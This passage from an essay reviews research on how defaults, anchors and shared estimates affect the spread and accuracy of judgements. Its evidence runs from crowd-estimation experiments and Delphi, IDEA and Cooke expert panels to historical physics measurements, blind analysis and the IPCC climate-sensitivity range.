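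Most of these studies concern choices that depend on people's preferences, such as which pension plan to join, and these have no true value to compare the choice with. The studies are therefore evidence of how often people keep a default, but not of whether keeping it makes an estimate more or less accurate. The 20 datasets in which people chose an amount, such as how much to donate, are the closest match to a parameter field. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect of defaults between those and the yes-or-no choices. However, these results do not show that 27% of modelling teams keep a value they would otherwise have changed.

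### When people see each other's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, measured both spread and error. They recruited 144 students in Zurich and divided them into 12 sessions of 12. Each student answered six factual questions about Switzerland five times. After every round, students saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's estimates for two others, and no information about other students' answers for the remaining two. Answers within 10%, 20% or 40% of the truth earned money in every round, so students gained nothing from conforming for its own sake.

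Lorenz and colleagues found that when students saw other people's estimates, the spread of estimates fell sharply but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. They measured that error on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to using the geometric mean. The true value also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an outsider who relied on the range would have been misled. Students became more confident after their estimates converged, although the group had not become more accurate. Tversky and Kahneman had already noted that people make a similar mistake when they trust predictions more because the inputs agree, even if the inputs agree only because they repeat the same information.

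The group's error did fall slightly, especially when students saw only the average. The first-round answers help explain why.

| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population density of Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 |
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border | 734 | 1,959 | 338 |
| New immigrants to Zurich | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 |

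*First estimates by all participants for four of the six questions in the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues.*

Most students guessed too low, but a few enormous guesses pulled the arithmetic mean far above the true value. Students saw this mean, and it acted as a shared anchor. Those who moved towards it usually moved up, which happened to be the right direction. In the pooled figures for the border question, a group that shifted 44% of the way from its geometric mean to the displayed mean, on the log scale, would have matched the true value. For the murder question, the best shift was only 8%, and a shift of more than 16% would have made the group's estimate worse.

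Convergence also helped the individual students. Lorenz and colleagues cite the identity that the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the true value is 0 and two people answer 1 and 3. The group's squared error is 4, the members' average squared error is 5 and the variance is 1. If both people change their answer to 2, the group's squared error stays at 4 while the members' average squared error falls from 5 to 4.

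Other researchers have found that seeing others' answers can also help the group. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls the result from Zurich surprising and cites an experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005), in which feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improved accuracy. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that the group's average improved when people exchanged estimates in decentralised networks, where nobody had more connections than anyone else. They attributed the improvement to the fact that people whose first estimates were more accurate changed them less.

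A little algebra shows why this pattern matters. Suppose each person moves a fraction w_i of the way from their own estimate x_i to the group's average. The group's average then changes by

−Cov(w, x)

which is minus the covariance between the fractions and the starting estimates. If everyone moves by the same fraction, the covariance is zero and the average stays exactly where it was, however closely the estimates converge. It improves only if the people on the wrong side move more than the others.

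If three people give estimates of −2, −2 and −5 on the log scale and the truth is −2, their average is −3. If all three move halfway to the average, their estimates become −2.5, −2.5 and −4, and the average is still −3. If the two accurate people keep their estimates and only the third moves to −4, the average improves to −2.67. The range shrinks in both cases.

The two experiments are therefore less contradictory than they appear. The benefit of exchanging estimates depends on whether the better-informed people keep to their own estimates. The Zurich experiment also had only 12 sessions, so its lack of a significant improvement doesn't prove that the true effect was zero. The structure of the exchange also matters. In Becker and colleagues' centralised networks, everyone could see one person's estimate, much as every team sees a shared default, and the group moved towards that estimate whether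 or not it was right.

*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* notes that groups choosing between options do better if members can revise their votes after seeing other people's independent votes. It argues that seeing other people's votes is harmful if members have not first cast an independent vote. This is a second reason to collect teams' own values before they see a default, and many formal elicitation protocols also start with private estimates.

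### Warnings, incentives and counterarguments

Warning people about anchoring, the obvious remedy, did not remove the effect in one experiment. *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores* explained the effect to its participants and asked them to resist it, but anchors still influenced the answers to 14 of the 18 questions. The warning may have helped somewhat, but there was no unwarned group for comparison.

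Paying people for accuracy appears to do little to reduce anchoring. Payment had little or no effect in the metastudy, which controlled the comparison. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found weaker anchoring in studies that paid for accuracy, but the controlled result deserves more weight and agrees with what Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974. Putting the anchor and the question on separate pages also made little difference, so moving a default to the previous screen of a form is unlikely to help much.

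Debiasing measures reduced anchoring in both the meta-analysis and the metastudy. The best-known technique is to "consider the opposite", or think of reasons why the anchor might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or low price. The price influenced the experts less when the researchers first asked them for arguments against it. A model's manual could easily include this technique by having users give two reasons why each default might be too high and two why it might be too low. The technique reduces the anchor's influence but does not supply missing knowledge, so the resulting estimates may be more independent without being more accurate.

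Experiments on whether more time weakens these effects have had mixed results. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found in four experiments that defaults had a clear advantage when people decided quickly, but little or none when they took longer. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues) could not confirm in four studies with 898 people that having less time to adjust draws estimates closer to the anchor. Anchoring disappeared in two of those studies, which makes them a weak test. The result still counts against the idea that people adjust step by step and stop too early, whereas the metastudy's results fit that idea fairly well. The cause of anchoring remains disputed, although the effect is well established.

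### From quiz questions to months of work

A team that works on a risk model for six months could be influenced by defaults more or less than a student answering a quiz question is influenced by an anchor. The team can look for data, consult specialists and test how much each parameter matters. The findings on knowledge and decision time suggest that this should weaken the influence of defaults. But the team also sees the default repeatedly, builds other assumptions around it and may have to defend any departure from it to a client or regulator. Lorenz and colleagues excluded competition, group pressure and authority from their experiment, and acknowledged that all three may add to social influence in real life.

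The questions also differ from those in risk models. Lorenz and colleagues chose facts that students were unlikely to know exactly but could guess at, and avoided facts about which the students had no clue. Even specialists may have no clue about many parameters of a catastrophic risk. People who know less anchor more in the laboratory, but nobody can infer from answers to a question about Chicago how far a biosecurity expert would follow a published probability of success.

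Quiz questions also have known answers, so Lorenz and colleagues could tell that the students' growing confidence was unjustified. A modelling team usually cannot look up the right answer, so more time helps only if the team can use it to find evidence. A brief experiment cannot show how often real teams do so.

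## Expert panels and whether narrower answers are more accurate

Organisations that have no data on a rare harm usually ask specialists. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining specialists' numerical judgements and how uncertain they are about them. Many versions let the experts see one another's answers and revise their own, after which the answers usually converge. Since the 1960s, researchers have asked panels questions with known answers to test whether their answers also move closer to the truth.

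### How a Delphi panel works

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s to obtain a reliable consensus from experts. Khodyakov (2023) notes that people often use that consensus in place of empirical evidence that does not exist.

A coordinator sends the same questions to every expert, and each expert answers alone. The coordinator then tells everyone the group's median and quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, and asks for new estimates. Nobody learns who gave which answer. Some coordinators also pass on the experts' reasons. After a few rounds, the median of the last answers becomes the group's estimate.

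In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) presented these features as protection against the faults of ordinary meetings. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant individuals, and written feedback keeps out irrelevant talk. Taking a median reduces the pressure to conform, because the group gets an answer even if its members still disagree.

Delphi also removes the advantage of speaking first that Hartmann and Rafiee Rad found in their simulations, since everyone answers the first round at the same time. The experts are instead anchored between rounds, when they see the median. The median is a better anchor than an arbitrary default because it reflects what the experts know. But if the questionnaire shows a default value, everyone sees it before answering the first round, and anonymity does not weaken its effect.

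### How the IDEA protocol changes the procedure

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Ecologists and biosecurity researchers in Australia developed it from the Delphi method, and some AI risk modellers have since adopted it. The experts study the question and each give a private first estimate. A facilitator then shows them all the answers and leads a discussion, in which they can clarify what the question means and point each other to data. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

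The experts don't have to agree at any point. Someone who stayed silent in the discussion, or gave way out of politeness, can still write down a different number. But the discussion exposes everyone to the first estimates, so it can anchor their later estimates as well as inform them.

IDEA also changes the order of the questions. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally a probability that the true value lies within the range. This order is meant to stop the best guess from anchoring the range. An expert who first writes "10 attacks a year" may then set the range at 8 to 12, while one who has to start with the lowest value must imagine a quiet year and may write 2. The order helps against an anchor that the experts produce themselves, but a default printed at the top of the page can still pull all three values towards it.

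### Spread and accuracy from round to round

In 1968 Dalkey's team at RAND ran a series of Delphi experiments with students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The questions were about the kind of facts found in an almanac, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students did not know the answers but knew enough to make an informed guess. First-round answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

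The spread of answers narrowed with each round, and more often than not the median became more accurate. Dalkey considered the gain in accuracy more important, since convergence would be undesirable if it moved answers away from the correct one. Over 287 questions, however, the second-round medians were only slightly more accurate than the first.

One experiment compared anonymous feedback with discussion. Twenty-three people answered 20 questions alone, saw the median and quartiles of everyone's answers, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time.

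| Change in the group's median | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After anonymous feedback | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After the discussion that followed | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| From the first answer to the last | 11 | 0 | 9 |

*Number of questions, out of 20, in Dalkey's experiment.*

These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. If feedback made no difference, at least eight of the 12 medians that changed would still improve about one time in five. In another experiment, written feedback did better than face-to-face discussion on 13 questions out of 20, which was not statistically significant either.

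Dalkey also checked the common belief that a group in close agreement is more likely to be right. Across questions, the correlation between the spread of the answers and the error of the median was only 0.26, so spread accounted for about 7% of the variation in error. When he averaged over many questions with a similar spread, the relationship was much clearer, and the average error rose in proportion to the spread. The errors were also larger than they would have been if the students' guesses had scattered randomly around the truth, so the students must have shared some misconceptions.

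This relationship concerns first-round answers, which the students gave independently. A wide first-round spread is a useful warning, though a weak one for any single question. By the later rounds, feedback has reduced the spread a great deal but the error only a little, so the narrow spread makes the group look more accurate than it is.

A later review by Rowe and Wright, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), compared Delphi with "statistical groups", whose members estimate alone and whose answers the researchers combine. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. If the methods were equally good and the studies independent, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Delphi was also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties, but it had no consistent advantage over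 other structured methods.

The comparison with statistical groups matters most here, because both methods draw on what the members know at the start, so if Delphi does better, the exchange must have added something. But a count of wins doesn't show how large the improvement was, and a small gain in accuracy can accompany a large and mostly spurious fall in spread. Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs from the original idea in important ways, which makes its results hard to generalise. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with their review, adds that the few validation studies often leave out the experimental conditions, so it is hard to tell which parts of Delphi improve accuracy.

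Woudenberg's *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) was more critical. He found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods of judgement, and he attributed the consensus mainly to pressure from the group statistics that the experts saw between rounds. The two reviews disagree more about accuracy than about conformity, and a panel's answers can become more accurate even when its members are conforming.

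The IDEA protocol has had fewer tests. In *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had 76 people in eight groups estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, then scored the answers against the outcomes. The pooled answers almost always beat those of individuals, and the second round improved the judgements further. This is encouraging because the participants were predicting real events within a specialist field. But the researchers could check the answers soon afterwards, and few estimates of catastrophic risk can be checked so soon.

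### Sackman's charge of manufactured consensus

Harold Sackman, who also worked at RAND, thought Delphi produced agreement through group suggestion. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), he argued that experts who see the median have in effect been given the "correct" answer, because they know the coordinator will publish it as the best estimate. Those who hold out also risk another tedious round of the same questions. He wanted to reserve "consensus" for agreement reached through new information and argument.

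His most striking comparison was with an experiment that Muzafer Sherif, a social psychologist, published in 1936. Sherif had people sit in a completely dark room and watch a fixed point of light. In the dark the light seems to drift, and people who judge alone give very different figures for how far it moves. When they heard each other's answers, their estimates converged on a group norm within about three rounds, even though the light had not moved. A Delphi panel needs roughly the same number of rounds to converge.

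Sackman also cited Dalkey's finding that telling people only the median produced as much agreement as telling them the median and other people's reasons. The agreement therefore probably didn't come from the reasons. Sackman doubted that experts thought hard about their answers. When he took part in two Delphi studies, he timed himself and found that he spent about a minute on a question if he wrote few comments.

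Some of these objections have good replies. Dalkey's students had knowledge to share, unlike people watching a stationary light in the dark. Pure conformity also can't explain why their medians improved, because a median doesn't shift when everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards it. Dalkey found that the size of people's revisions depended on how far their first answer was from both the median and the true answer. The students could see the median but not the true answer, so some knowledge must have guided their revisions.

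Delphi does not require a consensus. Dalkey expected that a wide spread might remain at the end, and the second-round answers in his experiments still covered a large range. But the reader of a Delphi study, or the coordinator who writes it up, may take a narrow final range as a sign of reliability. Daye (2018), in a history of the method, concludes that treating convergence as consensus does not appear to be justified for the most common form of Delphi today.

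Sackman's call to abandon conventional Delphi went further than his evidence. After examining about 150 studies, he acknowledged that he had suggested but not proven that most Delphi results are unreliable. His critique of the experiments that favoured Delphi was more careful. In one, by Campbell, Delphi groups forecast economic indicators better than face-to-face groups. Sackman objected that the face-to-face groups had no leader and had to follow a timetable designed to match the Delphi rounds, which made them easy to beat. He also cited a software estimation study by Farquhar in which the face-to-face groups did much better.

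Sackman's demand for external validation has held up best. He argued that Delphi's accuracy remains suspect until someone checks the answers against independent facts. Dalkey's almanac questions allowed that check, but a panel that forecasts distant events usually has no facts to check its answers against. If its answers narrow, that fits both Dalkey's account and Sackman's.

### Panels at work

Most panels outside the laboratory follow neither Delphi nor IDEA. They meet, look at numbers that someone prepared beforehand, and try to agree. Such groups can also anchor. *The anchoring-bias in groups* (de Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu, 2018) reports three studies in which cooperative decision-making groups were susceptible to anchors. Two Swedish studies describe how this may happen in institutions.

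*Akademiska omdömen under osäkerhet* ("Academic judgements under uncertainty"; Roumbanis, 2015) describes ten Swedish Research Council panels that Roumbanis and two colleagues observed in 2013. The panels assessed grant applications in the natural and engineering sciences. Over the summer, usually three reviewers read each application separately and graded its originality, its scientific quality and the applicant's competence from 1 to 7. The Council's software then combined the grades into an average ranking, which was the starting point for a two-day meeting.

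Up to that point the procedure resembles the first round of Delphi, but in the second round reviewers stated and defended their grades in front of one another, under time pressure, and had to agree on common grades. One told the others, "I am worried that we are sticking with our initial ranking". Three of the Council's administrators said that the reviewers seemed spellbound by the numbers, although everyone knew how misleading they could be. On the second day of a meeting, another administrator warned a panel not to change too much, because that would undo some of the previous day's work.

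Roumbanis attributes this to "collective anchoring", which he thinks arises from the combination of grading scales, the average ranking and the effort to reach consensus. In a later version of the study, *Academic judgments under uncertainty* (2016), he suggests that some of what people call luck in grant review may be this kind of anchoring.

In one dispute, one reviewer graded the main criteria 6, 6 and 6, and another graded them 2, 3 and 2. Neither would give way, and after a long argument the chair entered his own grades of 4, 4 and 4. Roumbanis reasonably asks what would have happened if the chair had started with fives. But 4 is about halfway between the two reviewers' grades, so a simple compromise would have produced the same result without any anchor.

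The average ranking has a similar problem. It combines the separate judgements of people who read the applications, so a panel that stays close to it may be using good information. Panels could also depart from it. In one case, a reviewer had rated an application very highly. A colleague offered to read it overnight, rated it much lower, and persuaded the reviewer to move it down too far to be funded. Roumbanis acknowledges that he is interpreting what he saw and did not measure the effect. A grant application has no known true grade, so nobody could say whether the panels' adjustments made the ranking better or worse.

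Bang and Liwång (2016), in *Influences on threat assessment in a military context*, studied a military intelligence institution with an explicit rule that analysts begin with recent assessments of the same area or threat. The previous assessment therefore works as a default. They found that this default affected both the threat level and the written assessment, and that officers were reluctant to lower a level that someone had already set.

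Swedish Defense University (2017) describes an experiment from Bang's doctoral research in which three groups assessed the threat to Swedish units in Afghanistan. One group received no earlier assessments, one received a small amount of material from them, and one received more. The group that received none departed furthest from the earlier assessments, while the other two stayed close to them. Most people in those two groups recommended raising the threat level, which Bang attributed to a preference for caution.

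The comparison with a group that saw no earlier assessment makes this better evidence of influence than observation alone. It doesn't show that the influence was harmful, because earlier assessments contain intelligence as well as a threat level. Bang thinks it would be nearly impossible, and inexcusable, to start every assessment from scratch. He asks analysts to be more open about their methods and more aware of how earlier work affects them.

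The reluctance to lower a threat level is the more worrying finding. Suppose the first analyst sets the level one step too high, and each later review gives equal weight to the previous level and to fresh evidence that points to the right one. After three reviews, only an eighth of the error remains. If the reviewers accept reasons to raise the level but not to lower it, the whole error remains however many reviews there are, and someone who reads the file after three reviews would see four assessments in agreement.

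### Testing experts on questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method called the "classical model", which tests experts by adding calibration questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives the three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

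The model scores each expert in two ways. Statistical accuracy measures how well the stated probabilities fit the true answers. With ten questions, about one true value should lie outside an expert's 5–95% range. If five do, the expert's ranges are probably too narrow, since a well-calibrated expert would miss that many only about once in 600 sets of ten questions. Cooke's own test also checks whether the true values fall evenly on both sides of the expert's middle value. The other score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges. The two scores are multiplied to determine the expert's weight on the questions the organisers actually want answered.

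Narrow answers alone add little to an expert's weight. Statistical accuracy typically differs by a factor of 10,000 or more between the best and worst experts on a panel, so an expert whose answers are very narrow but often wrong may get no weight. By contrast, the Delphi procedure does not itself penalise experts whose answers cluster around a wrong value.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes and ice sheets to airport safety. About a quarter of the experts (133) gave probabilities that passed a standard statistical test at the 5% level, but most panels had at least one expert who passed.

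They then checked whether weighting the experts by performance works on new questions. They calculated the weights from about 80% of the calibration questions in each study, tested the weighted answer on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies, where the score is accuracy multiplied by informativeness.

The performance-weighted answers had the higher combined score because they were narrower. They were somewhat less well calibrated, with an average statistical accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the user needs. An engineer choosing a safety margin, for example, may prefer a wide range that more reliably contains the truth. These results also come from the method's own developers. The weights were unstable for some panels, too. In a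 study of ice sheets with 20 experts, seven experts' weights swung between 0 and 1 depending on which calibration questions Cooke and colleagues used.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in accuracy or only in luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times to create imaginary experts who differed only by chance. If the real experts' differences were also due to chance, the original panel's average accuracy should exceed that of 95% of the shuffled panels in about two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Dalkey had found something similar among his students, whose accuracy on odd-numbered questions correlated at about 0.4 to 0.6 with their accuracy on even-numbered ones.

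### Calibration questions and rare catastrophes

Calibration questions can also show whether a panel learned anything between rounds, although the classical model mainly uses them to weight experts. The organisers would have to include them in every round and give the same feedback on them as on the real questions. If the risk model supplies defaults for the real questions, the calibration questions need defaults of similar quality. Otherwise the experts may show good judgement on the calibration questions and then copy the defaults on the real ones.

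Suppose that the spread of the experts' answers falls from 0.8 to 0.3 log units on both the calibration questions and the real ones. If the typical error of the median on the calibration questions also falls, from 0.5 to 0.3 log units, the panel has learned something. If it stays at 0.5, the experts have only moved closer together. The answers to the real questions could be the same in both cases. Giving different groups different defaults would not distinguish between the two cases, because it measures only how much the defaults shift the answers.

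Testing whether narrower answers are more accurate takes more questions than most panels ask. Many of Cooke's studies had about ten, and Dalkey's test, with 20, was too small to distinguish a modest improvement from luck. A single panel is rarely enough, so the organisers would need to pool results from several panels that used the same procedure.

It is harder to tell whether success on calibration questions carries over to the real ones. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, recount a dispute about this. Bolger and Rowe argue that calibration questions mostly reward skill at describing probabilities, so someone who knows little about the subject can outscore an overconfident specialist. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward good calibration, and he sees no reason why it should disappear on the real questions. Rae and Alexander note that 25 years of debate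 had not produced fully persuasive evidence for either side.

The evidence is especially thin for catastrophes, because experts on such risks always have to go beyond the available data. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing only where it concerns local causes that people understand well. If an attack has never happened, a panel's organisers can write calibration questions about its more ordinary parts, such as how often intruders get past one stage of a computer network, but not about how often a successful attack turns into a catastrophe. If the experts' answers to that last question converge, the organisers have no comparable case to help them find out why.

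## Published numbers over decades

Physicists have measured the speed of light and other constants of nature many times, publishing each value with an estimate of its error. Decades later, anyone can check both against a better measurement. The physicists knew the earlier values while they worked, so the record shows how published numbers affect later ones over a far longer period than any laboratory experiment. Climate scientists have a similar record of estimates for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, but nobody yet knows the true value.

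### Error bars that were too small

*Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values of the constants and found that the stated uncertainties consistently understated the real errors. One measure of overconfidence is the surprise index, the share of true values that fall outside ranges meant to contain 98% of them. It should be 2%, but in laboratory studies of people's confidence in their own estimates it is typically between 20% and 40%. Henrion and Fischhoff considered the physicists' overconfidence comparable to what psychologists had found.

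The statistician Youden had reported earlier, in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their values almost always differed by a large multiple of the estimated error. Laboratories often based that estimate on repeated readings under controlled conditions. Repetition reveals random error, which changes from one reading to the next, but not the error from a badly calibrated instrument, which shifts every reading the same way, much as a wrong default shifts every team's answer. *Not Normal* (2016), a study of reported uncertainties, found that errors from such unknown problems appear to follow power laws, which make very large errors much more common than a bell curve predicts.

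Physics has its own default values. Specialists periodically combine the best measurements of each constant into a recommended value, which other scientists use without repeating the work. In 1963 the recommended value for the inverse of the fine-structure constant, which describes the strength of the electromagnetic force, was 137.0388 with an uncertainty of 0.0006. The modern value is 137.0360, so the recommendation was off by almost five times its stated uncertainty. The compilers had discarded the wrong part of the conflicting data.

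None of this shows that physicists conformed to one another. Laboratories whose values differ by many times the stated error are overconfident, but they aren't copying each other, which would bring their values closer together than their error bars imply.

### The speed of light, 1935 to 1950

*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) describes one such case of close agreement. In 1935 Pease and Pearson published a measurement of the speed of light from an experiment that Albert Michelson had begun in California before his death. They had taken almost 3,000 readings with a rotating mirror and claimed more precision than anyone before them. Anderson and Hüttel then used a different method, based on a photoelectric cell, and got almost the same value. In 1942 Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended 299,776 kilometres per second. A few years later, measurements by Essen, Bergstrand and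 Aslakson were significantly higher.

| Published value | km/s | Stated error | Distance from today's value, in stated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | 6 | 3.1 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Birge's recommendation, 1942 | 299,776 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 | 9 | 0.1 |
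| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

*Values given by Isaac, compared with the present value of 299,792.458 km/s.*

An error bar of one standard deviation should contain the true value about two times in three. All five error bars from 1935 to 1942 miss it, and all five values are too low. The four measurements behind Birge's figure also lie within 5 km/s of each other, although their stated errors run from 6 to 15 km/s. If those errors were independent and correctly sized, four values would agree this closely only about once in 90 times. Two of the four are Anderson's, which makes the agreement somewhat less surprising. But in 1957 Birge looked back at eight results from six investigators and four methods, and found that they agreed on average twice as well as their errors implied.

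Birge had contributed to the problem by suggesting 299,776 in 1934, based partly on preliminary data from the Californian experiment. He also set the experiment's error at 6 by using only the readings he judged good. With all the readings, the error would have been about 13, and the result would have missed the modern value by only 1.4 standard deviations.

Wartime use of radar helped expose the mistake. British engineers who guided bombers by timing radio signals found that the official speed of light gave them systematic errors, which largely disappeared when they used 299,787.6 km/s. Aslakson, who was adapting a similar American system for surveying, found that his radar distances did not match distances measured on the ground. He checked his equipment and calculations for other faults, and only as a last resort worked out which speed of light would remove the discrepancy. Mary Jane Camplair's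 separate analysis for the Army Map Service implied nearly the same speed. The surveyors could check their results against known distances on the ground, which laboratories comparing results with each other could not do.

### How honest corrections can produce false agreement

Birge thought the explanation lay in when physicists stop looking for mistakes. In his account, a delicate experiment at first gives results far from the accepted value, so the investigator searches for sources of error until the result comes close to that value, and then stops searching.

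In a hypothetical experiment, two faults lower the measured speed of light by 25 and 17 km/s. The true speed is about 299,792 km/s, so the physicist first gets 299,750. That is far from the accepted value of 299,776, so she searches until she finds the larger fault. She properly corrects it, which brings the result to 299,775, and she publishes because this is close to the accepted value. Had the accepted value been 299,792, she would have kept looking and might have found the second fault.

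A correction can increase agreement and still be right. Anderson's 1937 value and Hüttel's were originally 299,764 and 299,768. A later correction for the way light travels through air raised both to 299,771, which was closer to both Birge's recommended value and the true value. The bias comes from researchers searching harder for errors when a result looks wrong than when it looks right.

In another case, a published result apparently drew a physicist away from a correct one. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. Their theory predicted a value of 1 and they obtained 1.02, but the correct value is roughly 2. According to Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, the American physicist Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, Barnett repeated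 his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

Jeng also reports the clearest statistical sign of conformity in Henrion and Fischhoff's data. Laboratories measured the ratio between the theoretical unit of electrical resistance and the standard kept by the US National Bureau of Standards. The experimenters knew that the ratio should be exactly one if every calibration was correct. Their results clustered so tightly around one that chance would produce such a cluster only once in 200 times. For the other constants that Henrion and Fischhoff examined, the values scattered too widely for their error bars.

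It is hard to say how common these episodes are, because historians pick out the ones that went wrong. The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements of subatomic particles, publishes plots of how the accepted values have changed. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag*, a blog post, quotes the group's view that the plots mostly show a "dull progression" towards greater precision around the first values, but disagrees with it. The group also knows of exceptions, such as a quantity in the study of how matter differs from antimatter whose measured values were systematically different before and after 1973. In 1980 the group warned of a "psychological danger" in tables of right answers, and pointed out that a result five standard deviations from the average of all previous experiments can still be correct.

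### Blind analysis

Physicists can prevent the stopping problem by hiding the result from themselves. In a blind analysis, someone adds a secret number to the data before the analysts see the data. The analysts look for faults, make corrections and settle their method before they learn the number and subtract it.

In the invented experiment, a secret offset of 40 would turn the first result into 299,790. Correcting the larger fault would give 299,815, but the physicist could not tell whether the result without the offset was close to the accepted value. She would have to use the condition of her apparatus to decide whether to keep looking for faults. If she found the second fault, the result would be 299,832, and subtracting 40 would give the right answer.

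The Muon g−2 Collaboration at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, used two layers of blinding when it measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Isaac explains that an outsider first shifted the rate of the clock that timed the data. Each of six analysis groups then received its own additional secret shift, so the groups could not steer towards each other's results. The collaboration removed those six shifts once every group had finished, and removed the clock shift only after deciding to publish. The result, published in 2021, differed from the theoretical prediction by 4.2 standard deviations. In 2025 theorists issued a revised prediction that no longer conflicted with the measurement. Analysts who had stopped when they matched the earlier prediction would have matched a value that theorists later revised.

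William Fairbank's group searched for free quarks, particles that should carry a third of the electron's charge. Jeng reports that the group measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and 0.328 on small metal spheres, in excellent agreement with the theory. Other experimenters found no free quarks, and critics suspected that expectations had influenced the group's complicated calculations. When the group repeated the analysis with a random offset, it obtained 0.189 and 0.253, which fitted neither the quark model nor any other major theory.

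The change is striking, but it involves only a handful of values, and Fairbank's group turned to blinding because people already doubted the results. The case shows that blinding can remove false agreement, but not how much error it removes in a typical experiment. A good test would have blinded and unblinded analysts work on the same data, for a quantity whose value was later known precisely. Blinding also has no effect on a fault that nobody thinks to look for, or on a wrong handbook value that every group uses in its calculations.

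Risk modellers could borrow part of the idea by having an organiser multiply a model's output by a secret factor until the team has fixed all its inputs. This would stop the team from adjusting the inputs to bring the total close to a published estimate. It would not stop a visible default from influencing the team's choice of value for a single parameter, because that influence comes before there is any output to hide.

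### The range for climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled and stayed at the new level. Hausfather explains in *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* (2018) that the extra carbon dioxide alone would cause a bit more than 1°C of warming. The rest depends on feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Clouds can amplify or reduce the warming and are the hardest part to calculate.

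In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Jule Charney estimated climate sensitivity at between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The committee relied on results from two early climate models and its members' physical intuition. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, adopted the range and published it repeatedly.

| Assessment | Range (°C) | Best estimate (°C) |
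|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 | 3 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5 | none |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5 | 3 |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 | none |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4 | 3 |

*Climate sensitivity in successive assessments.*

Derbyshire and Morgan (2022) note in *Is Seeking Certainty in Climate Sensitivity Measures Counterproductive* that the Charney range kept reappearing even as climate models became more sophisticated. In its 1990 report, for example, the IPCC reviewed models that gave sensitivities from 1.9°C to 5.2°C and concluded that these results did not justify changing the previously accepted range. The IPCC therefore treated the old range as a default, to be kept without new justification unless new evidence showed it was wrong.

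### A fixed range with changing meanings

Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued in 1998 that the range worked as an "anchoring device". They meant this socially, in that the stable numbers kept climate modellers, other scientists and policymakers using a common reference point, even when each group understood the numbers differently. This differs from the psychological claim that people's estimates shift towards a number they have seen, although both could be true.

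Van der Sluijs and colleagues identified several ways in which scientists kept the same range while their ideas changed. They could move the best estimate within the range, as the IPCC did when it lowered the estimate from 3°C to 2.5°C. They could also support the range with different models and arguments, or leave open how likely the true value was to lie inside it.

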